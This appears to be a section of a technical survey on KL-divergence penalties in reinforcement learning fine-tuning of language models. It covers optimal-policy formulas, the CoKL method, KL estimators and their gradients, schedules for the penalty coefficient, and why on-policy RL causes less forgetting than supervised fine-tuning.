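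For text, researchers can also treat a whole answer as one action. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so without discounting this selects the same policy as the step-by-step method. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler score for each next token, the average reward the frozen model would earn for writing the rest of the answer. In a game with chance events, reweighting whole games by their reward would also make lucky dice rolls more likely, which no policy can do. The step-by-step method avoids this by changing only the agent's own choices.

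### Pass-or-fail rewards

When a program checks the answers, the reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula then multiplies the probability of every passing answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the failing ones alone before dividing by Z. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the passing answers have a total weight of p·e^(1/β) and the failing ones 1 − p. The new success rate is

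p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by e^(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2. If the reference policy passes once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy still passes only about 13% of the time. A policy that always passed would have a KL divergence of at least ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference policy. At 0.2 per nat, the penalty would be at least 1.4, which exceeds the reward of 1 for passing.

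*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this result and also derives the best success rate under a penalty on KL(π0‖π). At β = 0.2 the two formulas give:

| Reference success rate | Best rate with KL(π‖π0) | Best rate with KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 80% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 94% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |

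The usual penalty, KL(π‖π0), most strongly limits skills that are rare under the pretrained policy π0. KL(π0‖π) instead penalises the fine-tuned policy π for abandoning failures that are common under π0, so some remain even on easy problems. Holding back a rare answer may be useful if the reward could be wrong about it, but when the reward comes from a reliable checker, it only makes correct answers less likely.

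The 13% figure applies to the plain reward, but popular algorithms often change the reward before using it. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how this changes the optimum. The gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate. At p = 0.001 the gap is about 32 instead of 1, and it never drops below 2. Even with a gap of 2, the formula gives a success rate of 96% at β = 0.2, starting from 0.1%. At the same β, the penalty therefore holds back rare skills much less in GRPO than it would with the plain reward.

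However, GRPO can only reinforce successes that it samples. A policy that passes once in a thousand attempts has less than a 2% chance of passing at least once in a group of 16 answers. If every answer fails, they all get the same score, and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. A rare skill can therefore stay rare because it is seldom sampled, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty.

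### The Bayesian interpretation

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the Bayesian interpretation of this formula in detail. Multiplying a prior belief by the likelihood of the evidence gives the updated belief, called the posterior. Here the prior is π0, the likelihood is e^(r/β), and the posterior is π*.

The example with three answers shows this. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't affect π* and makes the rewards −1, −0.5 and 0. At β = 0.5 the likelihoods become 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can be read as the chance that a judge approves each kind of answer. If the reference policy writes an answer and the judge approves it, the probability that the answer is vague, partial or complete is 0.40, 0.39 or 0.21, the same as for the policy in the table. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the answers the judge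 approves, about 24% of them, therefore produces this behaviour without training.

Training approaches the same posterior by another route. Dividing J by β and rearranging gives

ln Z = E[r]/β − KL(π‖π0) + KL(π‖π*).

Since the last term can't be negative, the sum of the first two is a lower bound on ln Z. Maximising such a bound is called *variational inference*, a standard method for finding the closest match to a posterior among the distributions a model can represent.

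In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used the sampling approach for agents whose weights they couldn't change. Their system runs several attempts at a task in parallel and periodically drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, guided by a small model that predicts future reward. With enough attempts, it outperformed agents trained with GRPO in tests that included online shopping and simulated science experiments. However, the experiments kept only the best attempt from each batch, which favours high reward more than a fair sample from the posterior would. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the idea is useful than that the system reproduced π*.

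Korbak and colleagues also used this interpretation to explain why RL on language models needs a KL penalty. With β at zero, the objective is the average reward, so any probability on an answer below the best lowers it. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy produces only that output, even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. A single answer may be acceptable in translation, but a model that keeps a range of answers can also represent uncertainty.

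When several outputs tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them maximises average reward. Training on the policy's own outputs then tends towards an optimal policy near the starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward nonetheless pushes the policy towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this push and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. This removes the push, so the penalty only has to keep the policy near its reference.

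The penalty also does not guarantee variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a way to prevent collapse, because every action with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps nonzero probability in π*. This is true, but the remaining probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, the vague answer in the example keeps a probability of about 0.0006, so few users would ever see it.

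GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, looked at the ratio between two outputs, in which Z cancels out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)]·e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

At β = 0.001, an output whose reward is 0.01 higher than another's becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to it. When two outputs have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same for every β, so if the reference policy writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. The optimal policy itself can therefore lack variety, and a better optimiser would only match it more closely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes adding reward to good outputs that are rare under the reference policy, just enough to make them as common as a good output that is likely under that policy. It reports that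 this improved diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

### How far real training follows the formula

Mroueh's experiment suggests that a short training run can end far from the optimum. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter language model for one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems, using GRPO with β = 0.1. The model's success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this β, the formula for GRPO predicts a success rate above 99% even on a question that the model solved once in a million attempts before training. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the formula assumes that the model trains on the question itself and these were new questions, but the difference is so large that π* is still a poor prediction of the result.

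Success rates on individual questions moved somewhat as the theory suggests. Some rose quickly towards 100%, while others went up and down. Questions with an initial rate of zero barely improved, which Mroueh takes as support for the theory. But those rates came from 50 samples, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time. It seems likelier that the model had too few successes to learn from than that its reference probability of success was exactly zero.

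Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the posterior, and that they couldn't explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of KL(π‖π0) throughout training. The trade-off curve offers a partial explanation. Near the reference policy, the largest possible gain in average reward is about σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under π0. If the reward is normally distributed under π0, this holds along the whole curve. But the curve joins the optima for different values of β, while a single run passes through policies that may not be optimal for any β. The square-root pattern is therefore consistent with training that stays near the curve, but doesn't prove that it does.

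When training can't match π* exactly, the direction of the divergence affects which policy it produces. The objective minimises KL(π‖π*), which gives only a small penalty for leaving out part of the target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this is why reasoning models lose variety, as they concentrate on some parts of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the target itself. Both explanations could be right, but only the problem with the target would remain if training matched it exactly.

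The Bayesian interpretation also doesn't determine β. Designers choose how strongly the reward counts, whereas evidence in ordinary inference has a definite strength. Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that RL is the wrong framework for aligning language models, partly because RL degenerates without a KL penalty while matching a target distribution works without RL. The algebra can't show which framework is right, since both descriptions share the same objective. Some recent methods for reasoning models also drop the penalty to encourage exploration, which would make little sense if every run without it collapsed. The interpretation is much more useful for showing what the objective favours than for predicting where a particular run will end.

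### Correctness-conditioned KL

With a pass-or-fail reward, the shortfall on rare skills comes from the part of the KL penalty that compares success rates. Let q be the reference policy's success rate and z the current policy's. KL(π‖π0) is the sum of three terms: the divergence between the success rates z and q, z times the divergence between the two policies' distributions over correct answers, and 1 − z times the divergence between their distributions over incorrect answers. The first term pulls the current policy back towards the old success rate, and the third penalises it for making different mistakes from the reference policy.

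*Correctness-conditioned KL*, or CoKL, compares only the two policies' mixes of correct answers. Researchers at the company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University introduced it in August 2026, in the paper that proved the pass-or-fail formula. It penalises KL(π0⁺‖π⁺), where the plus sign means that the policy is restricted to its correct answers and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and its correct answers use algebra three times as often as geometry. Under CoKL, a policy that always solves the problem with the same three-to-one mix has no penalty and is the optimum for every β.

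As β approaches zero, the optimal policy under the ordinary KL penalty approaches the one under CoKL, because equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the pretrained policy. Any advantage of CoKL over a tiny ordinary penalty must therefore come from imperfect training. A tiny ordinary penalty does little to prevent drift among the correct answers during training, whereas CoKL can strongly limit that drift without holding down the success rate.

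Before CoKL training, the frozen model writes eight answers to each of a set of problems. The correct answers are stored, and problems without any are dropped. During training, the CoKL term raises the probability of the stored answers and lowers that of the current model's own correct answers to the same problems. The two effects cancel when both sets of correct answers have the same distribution. If none of the current model's answers is correct, the term only trains the model to reproduce the stored answers.

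The researchers first tested CoKL in a small simulation with 48 kinds of problem and 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each kind. The reference policy learned to imitate a distribution that was right 10% of the time. At settings where each method was about 96% correct, CoKL kept using more of the correct actions than ordinary KL penalties in either direction or a bonus for randomness.

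They then trained three Qwen3 language models on mathematics and afterwards on chat, using a frozen copy of each model, saved between the two stages, as the reference. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests and a reward model's score for chat. "Replay" means training on the frozen copy's correct answers without CoKL's balancing term.

| Method during chat training | 0.6B: maths | chat | 1.7B: maths | chat | 4B: maths | chat |
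|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Replay | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

CoKL preserved mathematics performance about as well as replay or KL(π0‖π). Its main advantage was in chat, where the smallest model scored five points higher than with replay. The paper reports overall gains of 2.37, 2.42 and 1.40 points over the best alternative, after rescaling the scores so that the model before chat training and the model trained without a penalty mark the ends of each scale. On the original scores, CoKL's lead in the average of mathematics and chat shrinks from 2.35 points for the smallest model to 0.12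 for the largest, and the latter is too small to separate the methods. KL(π‖π0) may have done poorly in the largest model partly because the researchers chose its coefficient using the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Most of the protection came from the stored answers. Without them, CoKL prevented only about 4% of the mathematics accuracy loss that training without a penalty caused in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 75% for full CoKL. The balancing term added less than 2 points of retention and about 3 points on the rescaled chat score.

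These language-model tests also don't match the conditions of the proof, which assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same problems, so that the reward can push success towards 100%. In the tests, the penalty applied to old mathematics problems and the reward only to chat, so nothing rewarded correct mathematics. CoKL by design mostly leaves the total success rate free to change. The results are therefore evidence about keeping an old skill. Only the small simulation tested whether CoKL helps a model improve at the task it is being trained on without losing its variety of correct answers.

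CoKL also requires a way to check answers automatically, which isn't available for many kinds of behaviour. It discards any problem that the frozen copy fails in all eight attempts, so the rarest skills get no direct protection. With CoKL, the first training step for the smallest model took 323 seconds, compared with 205 without a penalty, though steps with the other penalties took nearly as long.

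## Measuring the divergence and setting the strength of the penalty

The formula for π* uses the exact divergence between two policies. Computing this for a language model is infeasible because it would require summing a term for every possible answer, so designers estimate it from the answers the model generates during training. Which estimator they choose and where they put it in the algorithm can change which policy the training produces.

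### One training step

In each training step, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model or an answer checker scores them. The current policy and the frozen reference then compute the probability of every token in those answers. Lambert's example code estimates KL(π‖π0) as the difference between the two models' total log-probabilities. The training program multiplies this estimate by β, either subtracts the result from the reward or adds it to the loss (the quantity that training reduces), and then updates the policy's weights.

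Suppose an answer with a reward of 1 has a log-probability of −40 under the current policy and −42 under the reference. The divergence estimated from this answer is the difference, 2 nats. If β is 0.1 and the penalty is subtracted from the reward, the answer's reward becomes 0.8.

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners also watch the divergence estimate throughout training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

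### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from samples. For an answer a that the current policy has produced, let r = π0(a)/π(a). The estimators are

k1 = −ln r,

k2 = ½(ln r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

Take the model that answers vaguely, partly or completely, and suppose that partway through training its probabilities have become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20:

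| Sampled answer | π0 | π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.56 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Partial | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Complete | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Average over π | | | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The true divergence is 0.24 nats. k1 and k3 are *unbiased*, meaning they are right on average, while k2 is about a quarter too high. But k1 is very noisy, and it is negative for the vague answer, although a true divergence is never negative. k3 adds the term r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's own answers and cancels much of the noise.

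The advantage of k3 over k1 is greatest when the policies are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 grew from 0.2% to 25% of the true value between the two tests.

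*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another way to reduce the noise, by averaging exactly over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the one the model sampled. All of these methods need answers sampled from the policy whose divergence they estimate. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 no longer estimates either KL divergence when the tokens come from any other source.

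### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the *gradient* of the divergence, which is how the divergence would change if each weight changed slightly. Changing the weights affects the average of k1 by changing both the value of k1 for each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. The correct gradient includes both effects.

If designers put the divergence estimate in the loss, the software differentiates the formula for each sampled answer, but the gradient omits how changing the policy changes the probability of sampling each answer. If they put it in the reward, the RL algorithm treats the penalty as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised answers less likely, but the gradient omits how changing the policy changes each answer's penalty.

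For k1, the first effect averages to zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely, and the changes in log-probability cancel when weighted by how often each answer occurs. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while putting it in the loss gives only noise. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out this error and found similar ones in the pseudocode and open-source code of several well-known projects, including GRPO.

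GRPO puts k3 in the loss. This pulls the policy back towards the reference, but Tang and Munos show that the gradient is that of KL(π0‖π). The pull comes entirely from the term r − 1, which is included only to reduce noise. Although k2 is a biased estimator, it gives the correct gradient when used in the loss.

In the example, each method would adjust the model's scores for the three answers (the numbers it converts into probabilities) as follows. A positive number makes the answer more likely.

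| Penalty | Vague | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | +0.32 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| k3 in the loss | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

The first row shows the correct gradient. It pushes hardest against the complete answer, which has become four times as likely as before. With k3 in the loss, the partial and complete answers get the same push, because their probabilities have risen by the same absolute amount.

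Putting k3 in the reward is much worse. Since k3 is never negative, it penalises the vague answer for becoming less common than it was under the reference. If the vague answer had fallen to 1%, k1 would give it a bonus of about 4, but k3 would give it a penalty of about 65, so the model would learn to avoid it even more.

Long answers pose another problem because many programs compute the penalty's gradient separately for each token, which ignores how an early token affects later divergence. In the earlier mathematics example, after opening with a guess, the policy had to depart further from the reference to answer correctly. A token-by-token loss doesn't count that extra divergence against the guess.

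When k3 is applied to each token in the loss, it penalises KL(π0‖π) in the situations that the current policy reaches, which is the same penalty as kickstarting in the NetHack experiments. GRPO's penalty therefore differs from the KL(π‖π0) in its written objective, and formulas for the best policy under KL(π‖π0) apply to GRPO only approximately.

### Effects on language models

The choice of gradient matters little while the policy stays close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave much the same reward at each level of divergence. Putting k1 in the loss produced the most divergence for a given reward, as expected, since that penalty does not keep the policy close to its reference.

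The methods differed much more when the policies started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter teacher on answers that the smaller model wrote. The correct token-by-token gradient steadily reduced KL(π‖teacher), while using k3 in the loss reduced it little. Accounting for each token's effect on later ones worked better still.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3, placing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every value of β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable in several runs, probably because of the added noise.

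The other two methods were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. However, the same β may not constrain the policy equally under the two methods, so part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty. Shah and colleagues also found that the output was less varied with k1 in the reward, and they could not explain the difference in accuracy.

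They also found that performance fell as β increased. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer code, the model trained without the penalty did best.

The penalty was more useful in *asynchronous* training, where some machines write answers with an older copy of the policy while others update the weights. This saves time, but the policy learns from slightly outdated answers. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, using long delays. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilised it with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The benefit doesn't depend on having the correct gradient, since none of the four is exactly right in this setting.

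### Choosing β

The simplest approach is to fix β for the whole run. The right value depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues kept the scale consistent by normalising their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's text.

Even so, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

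e = (KL(π‖π0) − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e).

In one experiment the target was 8 nats. A measured divergence of 8.8 nats would give an error e of 0.1 and raise β by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the cut-off would reduce it to 0.2, so β would rise by only 2%. A single noisy estimate therefore can't change β much, but doubling β takes at least 35 updates, and the policy can overshoot its target during that time. A hard limit built into the network would prevent this.

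Designers using the controller must still decide how much divergence to allow. Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger divergence brought a higher reward but less natural text, so the target has to balance reward against naturalness.

Another approach is to start with a strong penalty and reduce it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* found that a high coefficient stopped its Minecraft agent from learning the new task, while a low one failed to protect the agent's old skills. The coefficient therefore started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 iterations, which left it at about 0.027. This schedule was meant to protect the old skills early in training and later let the agent maximise the reward, however much its behaviour had to change.

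Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) used the same method for another Minecraft agent in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*. They started the coefficient at 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.999 each iteration, which halves it about every 700 iterations, twice as fast as in the earlier project. They froze almost all of the pretrained network and trained small added modules for separate goals, each about 2% of the network's size. They still considered the penalty important, which suggests that freezing most of the weights is not enough to keep behaviour close, but they did not publish a comparison without the penalty.

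A fixed schedule does not adjust to the policy's progress. If the agent takes longer than expected to reach the part of the game where it needs an old skill, the protection may fade before the agent can practise that skill. A controller like Ziegler and colleagues' would respond to the measured divergence, but it would also keep the divergence near the same target at the end of training, when the designers may want the policy to move further.

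β can also vary between examples. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, using a formula that contains β and the reference policy. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate whether a slightly higher or lower β would separate the two answers better, and adjust it for that pair. They do this by combining outputs that the two models have already computed, so it needs no extra runs of either. Their method outperformed DPO with a fixed β and most of its variants on chatbot tests.

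### Clipping limits each step

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, also keeps the policy from changing too quickly, but it compares the policy with a much more recent version of itself. Collecting new experience is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. To limit how much these change the policy, it computes the ratio between an action's current probability and its probability when the agent collected the batch. PPO then applies *clipping*, so that once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective.

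After each batch, clipping measures change from the updated policy. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 and always appears in good answers. With a limit of 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability above 0.012 in the first round. But the next round can raise it to 0.0144, and after 25 rounds it can reach 0.95. Each round stays within the limit, but the policy ends up far from π0. A penalty measured from π0 would have grown throughout.

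Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far each step moves the policy. It only stops the objective from increasing once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes the limit, and updates for other tokens can still push the ratio past it because all tokens share the same weights. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect.

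The Minecraft agent stalled without a KL penalty, even though it still had PPO's clipping with the usual limit of 0.2 in either direction.

### Dropping the penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can diverge far from the initial model. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, with no learned reward model to exploit. Dr. GRPO, another variant from the same month, also drops the penalty, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in omitting it. Removing the penalty also saves memory, because training no longer needs a frozen copy of the model.

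DAPO's argument shows that staying close to the original policy could do harm, but not that it has no benefits. Using an answer checker is a better reason to drop the penalty, because the checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. But this addresses only the concern about a flawed reward, and the model may still lose old skills. In the CoKL experiments, the smallest model lost most of its mathematical ability when it trained on chat without a penalty.

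Recipes without a penalty keep training stable in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists clipping, dynamic sampling and changes to how the algorithm normalises rewards. Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose answers all pass or all fail, because they provide no useful comparison. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens can become common sooner. In ten rounds, a token that starts with a probability of 0.01 could reach 0.12 instead of 0.06. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without a KL penalty the policy may still drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

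The penalty has sometimes been necessary even when answers can be checked. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training a model to answer spatial questions about videos easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented the collapse. With β that small, 100 nats of divergence would lower the reward by only 0.01 points, so the penalty barely changes which policy is best. It probably helped by steadying the updates during training. The paper suggests the result may be specific to this kind of problem.

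### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy barely changes. Its recipe therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser, which uses past gradients to set the size of each update. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, does the same. According to the survey, the dominance of the KL term is why ordinary training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

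*Scaling Up RL* also reports that a KL penalty preserved variety in the model's output better than DAPO's techniques or changing the randomness of sampling. This is a reason to keep some penalty even when the reward is reliable, though resets weaken the link to the original model.

The formula for π* shows how much the resets weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so n rounds give the same result as a single round with β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore take the model with three answers as far from the original as a single round at β = 0.1, where it almost always gives the complete answer.

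With enough resets of the reference policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go, so it acts much like clipping, but over a longer period. Designers who want to keep the original model's skills would need to protect them in some other way.

Resetting the reference and reducing β can therefore have the same optimum, but they give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that used β/n in round n and kept the original reference. The schedule did better than a fixed β, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round, which a weaker penalty from the original model doesn't do. Training for longer between resets also gave a better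 trade-off between divergence and a more trusted measure of reward, but took more compute.

However, Lee and colleagues point out that TR-DPO, a version of DPO that periodically updates its reference, does so whether or not the policy needs more room, which may lead to more divergence than the improvement requires. Shah and colleagues, on the other hand, cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

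In recipes published in 2026, the use of a KL penalty seems to depend mainly on the kind of reward. RLHF, which uses a learned reward model, mostly keeps the penalty, and Lambert notes that an earlier RL checkpoint can serve as the reference. For problems with checkable answers, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO without a KL term by default. Open-source software supports both approaches. Shah and colleagues list settings for k1 in the reward in three popular libraries, and note that a fourth, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL term. This evidence comes from academic papers and open-source projects, and the largest commercial training runs may use different methods.

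## Why training on the policy's own outputs keeps it closer

Models trained without a KL penalty forgot severely in the CoKL experiments. In several other experiments, however, models trained by RL without a penalty forgot very little, and much less than models trained by SFT. A popular explanation is that RL uses *on-policy data*, meaning outputs that the policy being trained has just produced, while SFT normally uses *off-policy data*, such as answers written by people or by another model.

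*RL's Razor* made the comparison with no KL term in the RL. The study trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, and trained the robot model OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The SFT data for mathematics and chemistry were correct worked answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the SFT data for the robot were another robot model's successful attempts. The study measured forgetting with six general tests for the language model and with opening and closing drawers for the robot.

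With either method, the balance between new and old skills depends on the training settings, so one run of each isn't enough to compare them. The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, then compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. RL raised accuracy on the new task and left the old scores almost unchanged, while SFT improved on the new task but lost old skills. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp drops in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old ability until it approached its highest accuracy on the new task. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

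### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, the researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs. This would take too much compute with language models, so they used a small image classifier. They trained it first on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then on the digits alone. The digit task was to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Many different policies can therefore do this task perfectly, as with most questions put to a language model.

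RL rewarded any correct answer. One version of SFT taught the network to label every even number 0 and every odd number 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even numbers and 1 and 5 for odd ones. After about 500 runs of each method, the researchers plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against KL(π0‖π), measured on digits. RL and both versions of SFT fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71.

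Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the classifier:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

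The results for the two KL directions are so close that the table gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The table gives much stronger support for looking at a policy's behaviour instead of its weights, at least in this network.

A correlation like this could arise because harsher training increases both divergence and forgetting. The researchers therefore designed SFT labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the original network's answers. For each picture, they kept the network's relative preferences among the correct digits and gave the incorrect digits no weight. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on outputs from a model trained by RL matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage in these tests therefore came from which correct answers the network learned, and SFT could have the same advantage with the right data.

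*RL's Razor* found that the updates that moved the policy furthest on digits also tended to point in directions that increased errors on clothing. It doesn't explain why changing how the network labels digits should harm its labelling of clothing.

### Own outputs or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in more than who writes the answers. It also pushes down the probability of wrong answers, while SFT only raises the probability of right ones. To separate the two, the *RL's Razor* researchers trained the language model on chemistry in four ways:

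| Source of answers | Learns from right answers only | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed data | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the policy and trains on the correct ones as SFT would. SimPO learns from pairs of good and bad answers, and here the bad ones came from another model. 1–0 REINFORCE retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. The source of the answers therefore affected forgetting much more than the use of negative examples did.

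Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and measured the average loss on other tasks, which included mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement:

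| Method | Knowledge: gain | Loss elsewhere | Arithmetic: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO, caused little forgetting when used to train models on arithmetic, but the models also learned little, so this is weak evidence that training on a policy's own outputs limits forgetting. GRPO learned far more than SFT without forgetting anything. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed its trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

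Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, its accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from each task's best level with SFT, and 2.3 points with GRPO. Dropping the KL penalty lowered GRPO's final average accuracy only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

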